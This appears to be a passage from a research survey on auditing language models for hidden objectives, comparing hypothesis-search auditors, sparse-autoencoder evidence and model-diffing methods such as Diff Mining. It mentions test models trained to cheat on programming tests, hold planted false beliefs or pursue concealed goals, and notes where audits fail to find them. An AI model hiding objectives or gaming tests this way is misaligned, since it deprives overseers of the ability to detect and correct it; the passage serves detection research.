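Searches in which a language model proposes hypotheses carry over well from dataset shortcuts to hidden goals. UNMASK used a language model to suggest rules for NLI, and the auditor in AuditBench does much the same through conversation. Both searches can miss behaviours that the language model does not propose. Evidence from inside the audited model can help, but not reliably. When the audited model was sceptical of AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs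 to 8. When the audited model cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to programming problems, but the auditor still asked only generic questions and failed to find the behaviour.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can reveal a hidden objective without a hypothesis about what that objective is. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose logits differ between the two versions. In the model with 52 false beliefs, it found "AI", the theme that connects all the beliefs, as well as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the beliefs is about. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method also relies on the changes made by fine-tuning. Neither method would reveal an objective that the earlier version already had.
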